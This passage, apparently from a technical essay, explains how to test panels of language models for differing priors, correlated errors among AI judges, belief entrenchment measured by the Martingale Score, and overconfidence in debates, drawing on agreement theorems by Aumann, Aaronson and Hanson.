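Copies of one model should pass this test, since any gap between them is sampling noise. When a gap between different models persists, step 4 helps show what causes it. A model that goes from 0.9 to 0.96 and one that goes from 0.1 to 0.25 have both multiplied their odds by about 3. They give the packet about the same weight but start from different probabilities for the claim, so more evidence of the same kind should bring them closer. If both models start at 0.5 and end at 0.8 and 0.4, one has multiplied its odds by 4 and the other by two-thirds. They weigh the evidence differently, and more of it may drive them further apart, so that panel needs information about the source.

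Models can appear to have different priors for two other reasons. First, they may use the probability scale differently, which is a real risk given the poor calibration that Shi and colleagues found. Questions with known answers will show whether a model assigns 0.95 to answers that are right only 70% of the time, and its probabilities can then be corrected before the comparison. Second, one model may have failed to work out what the packet implies. A test of priors should therefore exclude questions whose answers can be calculated from the packet, because those test computation.

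Aaronson's regress suggests a further step. A model's opinion before it sees the packet already reflects its training data, so the gap between two models may come from a fact that only one of them learned. To test this, the panel's operator can ask each model to list the facts its answer depends on, check them, add the correct ones to the packet and run the blind round again. If the gap closes, it came from a difference in information, and the panel has benefited from having both models. If the panel does use personas, the operator can also swap them between the models to see whether the disagreement follows the persona or stays with the model.

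If the panel then discusses the question, the solo runs of Fadel and colleagues are worth copying. Two sets of members start from the same blind answers, and one set talks while the other reconsiders alone for the same number of rounds. Only the difference between the two sets is an effect of the discussion. If a gap survived the identical packet and the added facts but disappears once the members talk, someone should be able to point to the argument or correction that closed it. Otherwise, the blind answers are the better record of what the panel thinks, and its report should include the split.

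## Counting the independent opinions on a panel

A panel tested for different priors may show none only because its members make the same mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may agree on a wrong answer because both learned the same misconception. The debate over human priors does not address this problem, because it is about why people who see the same facts still disagree.

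Bob and Carly also shared a prior, but their agreement drew on two separate pieces of evidence. Members of an ordinary panel share their evidence too, so a second member's answer is useful only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Two bookkeepers who add up the same column by hand will rarely make the same mistake, so matching totals are good evidence that the sum is right. If both use the same spreadsheet formula, their totals will match even if the formula is wrong.

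### How shared mistakes weaken agreement

Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 30 wrong. The value of their agreement depends on how many of those wrong answers they share.

| Questions both get wrong | Correlation of their errors | Questions on which they agree | Share of agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 58 | 84% |
| 17 | 0.38 | 74 | 77% |
| 30 | 1 | 100 | 70% |

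If the models erred independently, both would be wrong on about 9 questions, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. As their errors overlap more, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In the last row they always agree, so the second model adds no information.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation for two models that judge false claims. If the models wrongly accept such claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept the same false claim at the rate

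p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance alone, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. A less correlated partner therefore helps only if it is not much less accurate.

### From correlations to votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent opinions that a panel with correlated errors is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it in this way:

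1. Collect questions with known answers, of the kind the panel will face. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 to 300 questions.
2. Have each member answer alone, as in a blind round, because discussion would make the answers more alike.
3. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and compute the correlation between every two members' scores.
4. Average those correlations to get r. A panel of k members is then worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) votes.

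The formula comes from the variance of the panel's average error. If k independent members each have error rate p, the share who are wrong on a question has variance p(1 − p)/k. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (k − 1)r, because each member's errors tend to coincide with those of the k − 1 others. The effective number is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance. It equals k when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For any positive r, it cannot exceed 1/r, however many members join.

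### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli's panel had nine judges (models that grade or label text) from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. In the main task, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli used their most common label as the right answer.

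The nine judges were individually wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391. The panel was therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five of the judges were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and no panel with this correlation could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges it had.

Kohli also simulated judges who had the same individual error patterns as the real ones but voted independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the real panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if the judges had voted independently.

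Three further tasks gave similar results. Two also tested inferences between sentences, and the fourth, RewardBench, asked which of two responses was better.

| Task | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Majority right | Best judge right | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
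| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt or making the answers more random barely changed the main result. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 votes.

More complex ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and a standard method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the independent prediction on any task. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

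Human annotators seem to be more independent. On the main task, Kohli estimated that ten of them would be worth 5.79 votes. But no group of ten labeled all the pairs. Kohli drew ten labels for each pair from the pool of a hundred. The comparison also favors people because their majority supplied the answer key. If most people misread a pair, their reading counts as correct, so their shared error isn't counted.

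Ambiguous sentences can't explain most of the result, although some of the models' answers that count as errors under the same answer key may be defensible readings. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

Recruiting models from different developers would have done little to make the opinions on Kohli's panel more independent, because the mean correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all of models from different families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the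 questions that both got wrong.

That work also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among judges that chose the better of two responses. Their main panel consisted of five small open-weight models, each with two prompts. The errors of these ten judges had a mean correlation of 0.206, which made the panel equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Three frontier judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right far more often, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. This may be because stronger models make fewer isolated mistakes, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions that mislead all of them.

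Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can make a comparison look conclusive when it isn't. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one system's responses. In one category, 28% of the sets gave a significant result when every vote counted separately but not when each pair counted once.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly above the 90.0% for the six frontier judges but below the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. The effective number is therefore a poor target on its own.

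*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between correlations within and across model families. Judges were asked whether product descriptions supported a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand being silver. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 configurations, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The mean correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But each family supplied only one model, so the 0.53 figure compares a model with itself under another prompt. Kohli compared different models from the same family, which may explain the much smaller gap in that study.

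By the formula, seven models with a correlation of 0.34 are worth about 2.3 independent votes, so the 14 additional configurations added only about a quarter of a vote. Three-judge panels averaged 91.8% accuracy when three models shared one prompt and 89.9% when one model used three prompts.

Many panels consist of copies of one model with the same prompt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined such copies on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. After the model's average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors of two copies were almost uncorrelated. Averaging over more copies therefore reduces the random scatter but leaves the model's average error on the question. Adding other models may not remove that error either, because the average errors of 15 small models had correlations of about 0.65, after adjustments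 that limited the influence of extreme questions.

Even when models from different families are less correlated, the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read truth judgments from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, the mean correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Someone choosing panel members has to measure the models' errors, because knowing who developed them is a poor substitute.

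### When a majority beats its best member

Scarinci and colleagues' panel was right on 95.2% of products, while its best single judge was right on 92.1%. Kohli's panel never clearly beat its best judge, although the two panels were equivalent to similar numbers of independent votes.

Part of the difference may come from the answer key. Software had assigned each product a label when generating the data, and Scarinci and colleagues sent a product to an expert only if the panel's majority disagreed with that label. For the other 88.9% of products, the label the majority and the software agreed on became the reference answer, so the majority was always scored as right and any judge who dissented was scored as wrong, even if the dissent was correct.

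An expert who audited 400 of these products overturned 3.0% of the labels. From the audit, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2.1% of all released labels are wrong. Correcting them would lower the panel's score to about 93.1%. The best judge's score could rise or fall by as much as 2.1 points, depending on how often that judge dissented correctly. The panel's real lead could therefore be anywhere from about −1 to 3 points.

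The lead may still be real, because panels with the same effective number of independent opinions can have majorities that differ greatly in accuracy. Here are two imaginary panels of three members, each answering 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Members who are wrong | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 questions | 55 questions |
| One | 39 | 6 |
| Two | 0 | 33 |
| All three | 17 | 6 |
| Majority right | 83% | 61% |

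With the errors spread evenly among the members, each member of either panel is wrong on 30 questions, and any two members of the same panel share 17 of those errors. Both panels therefore have a correlation of 0.38 and are worth 1.7 votes. Panel A's majority does better than any member alone, because most errors are isolated and the other two members outvote the one who is wrong. Panel B's majority does worse, because two members are often wrong together and outvote the one who is right. Scarinci and colleagues' judges may have been more like Panel A.

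The comparison also depends on how much better the best member is than the others. Kohli's panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average judge on the main task. That gain is useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best, and identifying the best judge requires questions with known answers too.

Panels A and B also differ in how often every member is wrong. This rate limits any vote, because a vote can't choose an answer that nobody gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine the rate. Chen tested 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the average correlation predicted 2.1%. Discussion can overcome this limit only by producing a new answer, as it did on some of Du and colleagues' questions.

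More often, a model on the panel has the right answer but is outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The effective number can rise while majority decisions become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key for up to 20% of their response pairs, so that judges biased toward a response's position on the page were wrong together. Majority decisions became less reliable, but the correlation among the judges' votes fell and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. When one group errs on questions that the rest get right, negative correlations between the groups can cancel the positive ones within them. An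 operator should therefore also use the known-answer questions to record how often majority and unanimous answers are right.

### Where the measure falls short

Panels usually work on questions whose answers nobody knows, so an estimate from questions with known answers may not apply to them. Hossain and colleagues found that the ten judges were worth 3.51 votes on one dataset and 2.89 on another, which concerned the safety of responses.

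The number can fall much lower in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a mean correlation of 0.77, so together they count as about 1.2 independent votes. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But some of the models' correlation is unavoidable. If three good forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error even though none reasoned badly.

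Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require known answers. An operator asks each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. On three datasets, this check showed that at least 2% to 11% of what two models jointly accepted was false. The actual figure, measured against the answer keys, was 8% to 37%. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it doesn't show that a panel is free of shared errors.

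A correlation between errors also doesn't show what caused them. Models may fail together because they learned the same misconception or because the question is hard for anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed two large sets of benchmark results and adjusted for each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

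But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a misconception, the questions it affects will look hard, and the adjustment will hide the shared mistake. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added models from other developers.

Measures of difficulty from outside the panel explain less. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people, which accounted for 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, or 13.5% when the questions were divided more finely. Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors. Adjusting for those errors left the correlation among frontier judges almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Either measure could miss what makes a question hard for frontier models in particular.

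The unadjusted correlation is the relevant one for deciding how much to trust a consensus, because a wrong answer that everyone gives misleads the operator whatever its cause. The cause matters when the operator wants to improve the panel. If the members share a misconception, adding a model without it would help, but if the question is too hard, another model will probably fail too, and the panel needs better evidence or a way to check its answers.

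## Testing whether reasoners revise their beliefs as the theorem requires

Carly changed her mind when Bob repeated his 1/3 because she could work out what the repetition implied. The second established explanation for why agreement theorems fail is that real reasoners can't do this kind of reasoning. They may share a prior and speak honestly, but lack the time to talk for long enough or the computing power to draw the right conclusion from what they hear.

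Revising beliefs is easy with nine cards. But if the state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, an ideal reasoner needs a probability for each of 2^10,000 combinations and has to revise them after every message. Aaronson proved that computational limits like these matter less than they seem to, though he had first conjectured that they were the real reason people disagree.

### How long a conversation agreement takes

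Aaronson's bound implies that two people with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. That is 1,000 messages when δ and ε are both 0.1, a million when both are 0.01, and 64 when both are 0.25. Aaronson notes that the world would be very different if any two people could reach even this last level of agreement after talking for an hour about future sea levels.

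The proof tracks the square of a person's opinion, averaged over all the states and weighted by the prior. Suppose the prior gives a claim a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows nothing more always says 1/2, so the average square is 1/4. Someone who knows whether the claim is true says 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the average square is 1/2. Learning never lowers this average, which can't exceed 1.

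Suppose Alice states her opinion and Bob revises his. If his new opinion differs from hers by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square of his opinion must exceed the average square of hers by at least δε². When Bob replies, Alice's average square rises above his in the same way if they still disagree by that much. The average square cannot exceed 1, so the disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) steps.

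The bound is surprising because it doesn't depend on how much the two people know, while the amount of communication needed to find the right answer usually does. If a question depends in an arbitrary way on n facts that Alice knows and n that Bob knows, they generally have to exchange on the order of n bits to get within 0.1 of the correct value. Agreement takes less communication because they can reach it without sharing most of their evidence.

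The messages can also be short. In one version, each person says only whether her opinion is well above, well below or close to the one an outsider would have formed from the conversation so far. This still takes on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, although the constant factor in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. In a group of N people who talk only to their neighbors in a network, the number is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two members, or 1 on a panel where everyone hears everyone.

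Stating opinions in turn isn't always the fastest way to agree. Aaronson constructs cases like the three-coin example of Shi and colleagues, but gives each person a long row of coins. Each coin that one person reveals resolves one disagreement but creates another, so the two keep disagreeing for nearly 1/ε² messages. They could agree after a single message each if they reported their first few coins with more and more random noise, without learning anything about each other's remaining coins.

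*Agreeing to disagree politically* points out that the bound assumes the messages are the only new information anyone receives. The bound also measures the chance of agreement by the two people's shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, they may fail to agree much more often than the bound suggests. In effect, both start the conversation expecting it to end in agreement. Aaronson contrasts them with real adversaries, who rarely expect to change their own minds or anyone else's.

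### What it takes to work out each reply

Limiting a conversation to 1,000 messages doesn't make it practical if each message would take a billion years to work out, so Aaronson designed a procedure for reasoners with limited computing power. Agreement alone can't be the standard, because two people who ignored their evidence and always said 1/3 would agree at once. Aaronson also requires that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows the true state and reads the whole conversation, be almost unable to distinguish the speakers from ideal Bayesians.

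The procedure assumes that each person can work out the answer to the question in any fully described state, and can randomly sample the states that either of them would consider possible. Before they talk, Alice samples states that fit her own evidence. For each of these, she samples states that Bob would consider possible if that state were the true one. For each of those, she samples states that she would consider possible if that one were true, and so on, with one layer for every message in the conversation.

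When Bob states an opinion, Alice gives more weight to the examples in which he would have said something close to it. Both also add a little random noise to the opinions they state, so that small sampling errors barely affect what they say.

Alice would need more than 10^16 examples for 16 messages if she drew only ten at each step, and the guarantee requires far more. Even for a 50% chance of ending within 0.5 of each other, Aaronson's estimate is more than 2^36,864 uses of the two abilities, a number with over 11,000 digits. The number of uses grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is about two million times as large when ε and δ are both 0.1 as when they are both 0.5.

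Aaronson nevertheless concludes that computing time is not a fundamental barrier, because the number of steps doesn't grow with the number of facts the two people know. Computer scientists often find much faster methods after finding a first one, and reasoners who can directly imagine the states that fit a conversation may need far less work. Having set aside the time and effort that talking and thinking take, Aaronson blames the common prior and argues that it is not a useful idealization for understanding disagreement.

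This answers only part of the objection, because nobody could carry out the procedure even if the difficulty doesn't grow with knowledge. The procedure also assumes that a panel member can draw examples of what a peer might be thinking. That requires knowing how the peer reasons, and panel members usually don't know who their peers are. Later work replaces full rationality with calibration conditions that limited reasoners can meet, but an operator still has to check whether a panel's members meet them.

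### When the dispute is about errors

In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Robin Hanson considers "Bayesian wannabes", who can't compute what an ideal Bayesian would believe but understand what being one means and try to come as close as possible. He takes two wannabes who would share a prior if they were ideal Bayesians, and who agree that their estimates meet certain easily computed consistency conditions. They can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

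Suppose Alice thinks a car is three years old, Bob thinks it is six, and both estimates are common knowledge. Aumann's proof implies that two ideal reasoners' estimates would have the same average over all the states consistent with what is common knowledge. Alice's and Bob's actual estimates differ by three years, so their average errors must too. Each would correct any bias they knew they had, so Alice thinks Bob's estimates are three years too high on average, and Bob thinks Alice's are three years too low.

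An average error, like the millionth digit of π, is the same number whichever state is true, so private evidence about the car can't justify different opinions about that average. Hanson (1997), in *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, announced an early draft of this argument under a more direct title, "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information". Aaronson objects that even if two Bayesian wannabes agree about everything that is the same in all states, Hanson's result gives them no way to settle the original question.

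If a panel's members have the same evidence and the same prior, all of their disagreement comes from how they reason. The panel's operator can help resolve such disputes by measuring each model's average error on questions with known answers. If one member overestimates quantities of a certain kind by 10% and another doesn't, that record is a better reason to trust the second than any further claim either could make about its own reliability.

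### Why nobody should be able to predict the next disagreement

A direct test of how people revise their opinions needs something observable, and Aaronson suggests one with an example in which Alice and Bob discuss whether useful quantum computers will exist by 2050. Bob says 5%, and Alice hears this and says 90%. In an ordinary conversation, she might expect Bob to move to 10% or 15% out of deference to a friend. But if both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, his next answer should average 90%.

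Bob's next estimate may be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. But Alice had already taken his 5% into account when she said 90%. If anything in the conversation was a reason to expect him to answer below 90%, it was also a reason for her to say less than 90%.

Strictly, 90% is what someone who has heard only the conversation should expect. Aaronson attributes this expectation to Alice herself, but she also has private evidence, so she may expect a different number. When Bob learned that the card was a 1, 2 or 3 and said 1/3, he knew that Carly would answer 1/2. If he had learned that it was a 4, 5 or 6, he would also have said 1/3, but he would have expected her answer to average 1/6. A listener who doesn't know which he learned should expect the average of 1/2 and 1/6, which is 1/3, the same answer Bob gave.

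If Bob shares his prediction by adding "you will go higher than me", Carly learns that the card is a 1, 2 or 3 and says 1/3 as well, which makes his prediction false.

*Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves the general result that if Alice and Bob have a common prior, Alice can't reliably tell Bob in which direction his later opinion will differ from her present one. The proof again compares averages over the publicly possible states. Alice's opinion, Bob's later opinion and Alice's forecast of Bob's later opinion all have the same average. If it is common knowledge that her forecast is at least as high as her opinion, the two must be equal in all of those states, because otherwise their averages would differ.

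Unlike Aumann's theorem, Hanson's result applies at any point in a conversation, after a single announcement, and even while the parties receive new private evidence. This makes it easier to test, though Hanson still calls such testing "far from easy".

The martingale property similarly requires that a single reasoner's next opinion equal, on average, her present one. If she expects to be more confident tomorrow, she already has a reason to be more confident today. Discussion can still help, because good evidence moves opinions toward the truth on average, even though the reasoner can't predict which direction that is.

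People can fail Hanson's test without reasoning badly. In the pair at 0.9 and 0.1, for example, each member can always predict which way the other will disagree, because their priors differ. An operator should therefore test for different priors first.

### How people do on the test

People appear not to revise their beliefs as the theorem requires. Cowen and Hanson cite a laboratory experiment by Hanson and William Nelson as evidence that people can consistently and publicly predict the direction in which others will disagree with them. If John says that a car is six years old and Mary then says three, Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will be above three. If Mary is rational, this suggests that John isn't making full use of the information in her answer. Their source is an unpublished manuscript from 2004 and they give no figures, so their account supports the direction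 of the effect but not its size.

*Diverging Opinions* (2012) describes an experiment in which participants kept disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree. They discounted evidence they had to infer from other people's actions, but not evidence they saw directly, which could explain the disagreement. They may therefore have been too skeptical of other people's ability to make decisions.

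*Disagreement Experiment*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes figures that appear to come from the same study. In the first round, when participants had no reason to favor either answer, about 20% favored one anyway. In the last round, after the disagreements had become public, participants weighted their own information more than twice as heavily as information from the five others in their group. Those who had made the first-round error weighted their own more than ten times as heavily. The rest weighted their own 50% more heavily, a difference that was not statistically significant.

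The post concludes that most participants were roughly right to discount the opinions of a group in which one person in five was unreliable. Some apparent stubbornness may be a sensible response to not knowing which of the others reason badly.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a measure for language models. They collected a model's probabilities for many claims before and after a step of reasoning, then fitted a straight line:

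change in probability = constant + M × earlier probability.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Here is an invented example with four claims.

| Earlier probability | Later probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

In this example M is 0.2. The model raised its probabilities for claims it had thought likely and lowered them for claims it had thought unlikely, so anyone who knew the earlier probabilities could have predicted the changes. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment. For a reasoner with the martingale property, M would differ from zero only by chance.

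They tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They ran each model without a system prompt, with one that told it to question its opinion, and with one that told it to argue only for the opinion it already held. In half of the settings, the model reasoned alone, step by step, and in the other half it debated a copy of itself that took the opposite side.

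| Questions | Reasoning alone: average M | Significantly positive | Debate: average M | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | 15 of 18 settings | −0.01 | 0 of 18 settings |
| Contested opinions | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 11 of 18 |

When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of the 54 settings. All three exceptions came from the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing opinion, even though that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. Even a score of 0.1 adds up because it applies to each step of reasoning, so two probabilities that begin 0.20 apart are 0.22 apart after one step and 0.32 apart after five. Telling a model to question its opinion made little difference. DeepSeek R1 was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other models.

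He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but the effect depends on the questions. For paper acceptance, in 13 of 18 settings the slope was higher in debate than in solitary reasoning. The debate slopes are also less precise. On contested opinions, several slopes of about 0.09 were not significant in debate, while a slope of 0.05 was significant when a model reasoned alone. Nonsignificant slopes in debate are therefore only weak evidence that debate removes the bias.

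He and colleagues also compared M with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Among models that reasoned alone about forecasts, an M of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and an M of 0.04 to one above 0.25. The study did not establish this relationship for paper acceptance, perhaps because the conference's decisions are noisy.

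A positive slope can also come from good reasoning that follows an overly cautious first answer. If claims that a model initially puts at 60% turn out true 80% of the time, careful thought should raise its probabilities for them, and M will be positive. In forecasting, the results count against this explanation, because higher slopes went with worse forecasts. For contested opinions, there is no answer key to settle the question.

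The probabilities came from a judge model, GPT-4o, rather than from the models under test. It read each chain of reasoning and estimated a probability after every step. It was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so M partly measures how the text affects a reader. It also received all the steps at once, so later steps could have influenced its scores for earlier ones. Its estimates correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each scored 20 problems or fewer. The judges evidently read the texts in similar ways, but this doesn't show that their estimates match the probabilities the models under test would have given if asked.

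### Confidence in debates with assigned sides

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each model argued an assigned side and, after every speech, privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two figures should add up to about 100%. The study also included three sets of debates between copies of the same model.

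| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies that knew they were equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies that knew the odds were exactly even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Copies that saw each other's figures | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished more than 75% confident of winning. Different priors might explain some of that, but they can't explain why confidence also rose when copies of one model debated each other. Telling the copies that their odds were exactly even corrected their opening estimates on average, but their confidence still rose during the debate.

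The Martingale Score alone could miss this kind of error. If every debater's confidence rises by ten points regardless of where it started, the slope is zero and the bias appears only in the intercept. An operator should therefore check the average change as well as the slope when members state their confidence in their own success or answers.

Although each model was assigned a side to argue, it was privately forecasting who would win, not rating the policies. A lawyer can likewise argue a client's case and still estimate its chances realistically. The role may still have affected the forecasts, because each model had just written a speech for its own side. When a prompt asked the debaters to think about why their opponent could win too, confidence rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. It rose by 6.7 points when copies believed that their opponent was highly skilled. Much of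 the increase therefore seems to come from thinking mainly about one's own side.

Prasad and Nguyen couldn't determine which individual forecasts were wrong because their AI judges contradicted one another and sometimes themselves, and awarded about 70% of debates to the side opposing the motion. But the two sides' forecasts add up to far more than 100% regardless of the verdicts. This finding applies most directly to panels that assign sides, and less to panels whose members are free to change their answers. When sides are assigned, weighting votes by confidence would reward a rise in confidence that the arguments may not justify.

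### Running the regression on a panel's transcripts

Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so anyone using newer ones should measure them directly. The regression needs only probabilities, so it also works on questions whose answers nobody knows.

1. Phrase each question as a claim that is true or false. Word about half of the claims so that the answer the members are likely to favor makes them false. Growing confidence then raises some probabilities and lowers others, so it shows up in the slope.
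2. Ask every member for its probability in the blind round and after each later round. If old transcripts contain no probabilities, a judge model can estimate them, but it should see only the text up to the point it is scoring, and the prompt should ask what the member believes.
3. Ask each member for an extra blind answer in a separate conversation, and keep it out of the discussion.
4. Subtract the blind answer that entered the discussion from the final answer. Fit a line that predicts this change from the extra blind answer. Do this for one member at a time, so that each question counts once.
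5. Repeat the procedure with members that reconsider alone for the same number of rounds, as in the solo runs of Fadel and colleagues.

The extra answer in step 3 prevents a misleading result. Suppose a model's average opinion varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, and its individual answers scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.15. If it simply answers afresh in the last round, regressing the change in its answer on its original blind answer gives a slope of about −0.26, because an unusually high answer tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low answer by a higher one. With a separate blind answer, the expected slope is zero. The scatter still shrinks any real slope somewhat but doesn't change its sign.

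The test also needs enough questions. If the blind probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the slope is about 0.04 with 200 questions and 0.08 with 50. A slope of 0.1 would then be distinguishable from chance with 200 questions but not with 50.

If the slope is positive both in discussion and alone, the members become more confident even without reading one another's answers. If it is clearly higher in discussion, talking adds to the effect. The operator can then use questions with known answers to check whether the blind answers were too cautious or the final ones are too confident. A member that ignores everyone also has a slope of zero, so a slope near zero does not prove good reasoning. To test for this, the operator can give one member a decisive fact on some questions and see whether the others revise their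 beliefs when they read it.

The variable used to predict a member's change must be something the member already knew. A member reads its peers' blind answers for the first time before giving its second answer, so they may properly influence that answer. After that they are no longer new, so the change from its second answer to its third should be unrelated to the gap between its own blind answer and its peers' average. If members that began below their peers keep rising in the third round, and those that began above keep falling, they are drifting in a way they could have predicted. The solo runs show how much of this drift would have happened without discussion.

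Some panels record probabilities only in the blind round and just answers afterward. The martingale property still limits how often their members should flip. Suppose a member assigns 80% probability to its answer on each of many two-option questions. Its final probabilities for those answers should also average 80%. Even if it ends up certain of every answer it keeps and just below 50% on every answer it drops, it can drop no more than 40% of them without lowering that average. A member that flips more often was overconfident in the blind round or gave way without good reason in the discussion.

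## Testing whether stated opinions match private ones

A panel member that changes its answer may not have changed its opinion. The third established explanation for why agreement theorems fail is that people don't say what they think. Carly could learn from Bob's 1/3 only because it was his real opinion. If she had suspected him of repeating it for some other reason, she could not have ruled out the 4.

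People may state opinions that differ from their best estimates for several reasons. A speaker may misreport to influence what a listener does, or repeat the majority's answer to avoid standing out in a group. People can also deceive themselves and sincerely state an opinion that they hold for reasons other than its truth. Asking someone in private is a good test for going along with a group, but it works less well for detecting deliberate misreporting or self-deception.

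### Misreporting to influence a listener

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. Suppose a contractor knows the true cost of a repair, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and a client sets the budget. The client wants the budget to equal the true cost, and the contractor wants it 0.1 higher. If the client believed every report, the contractor would add 0.1 to each one. A client who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the contractor would add more, and no exact figure would be credible.

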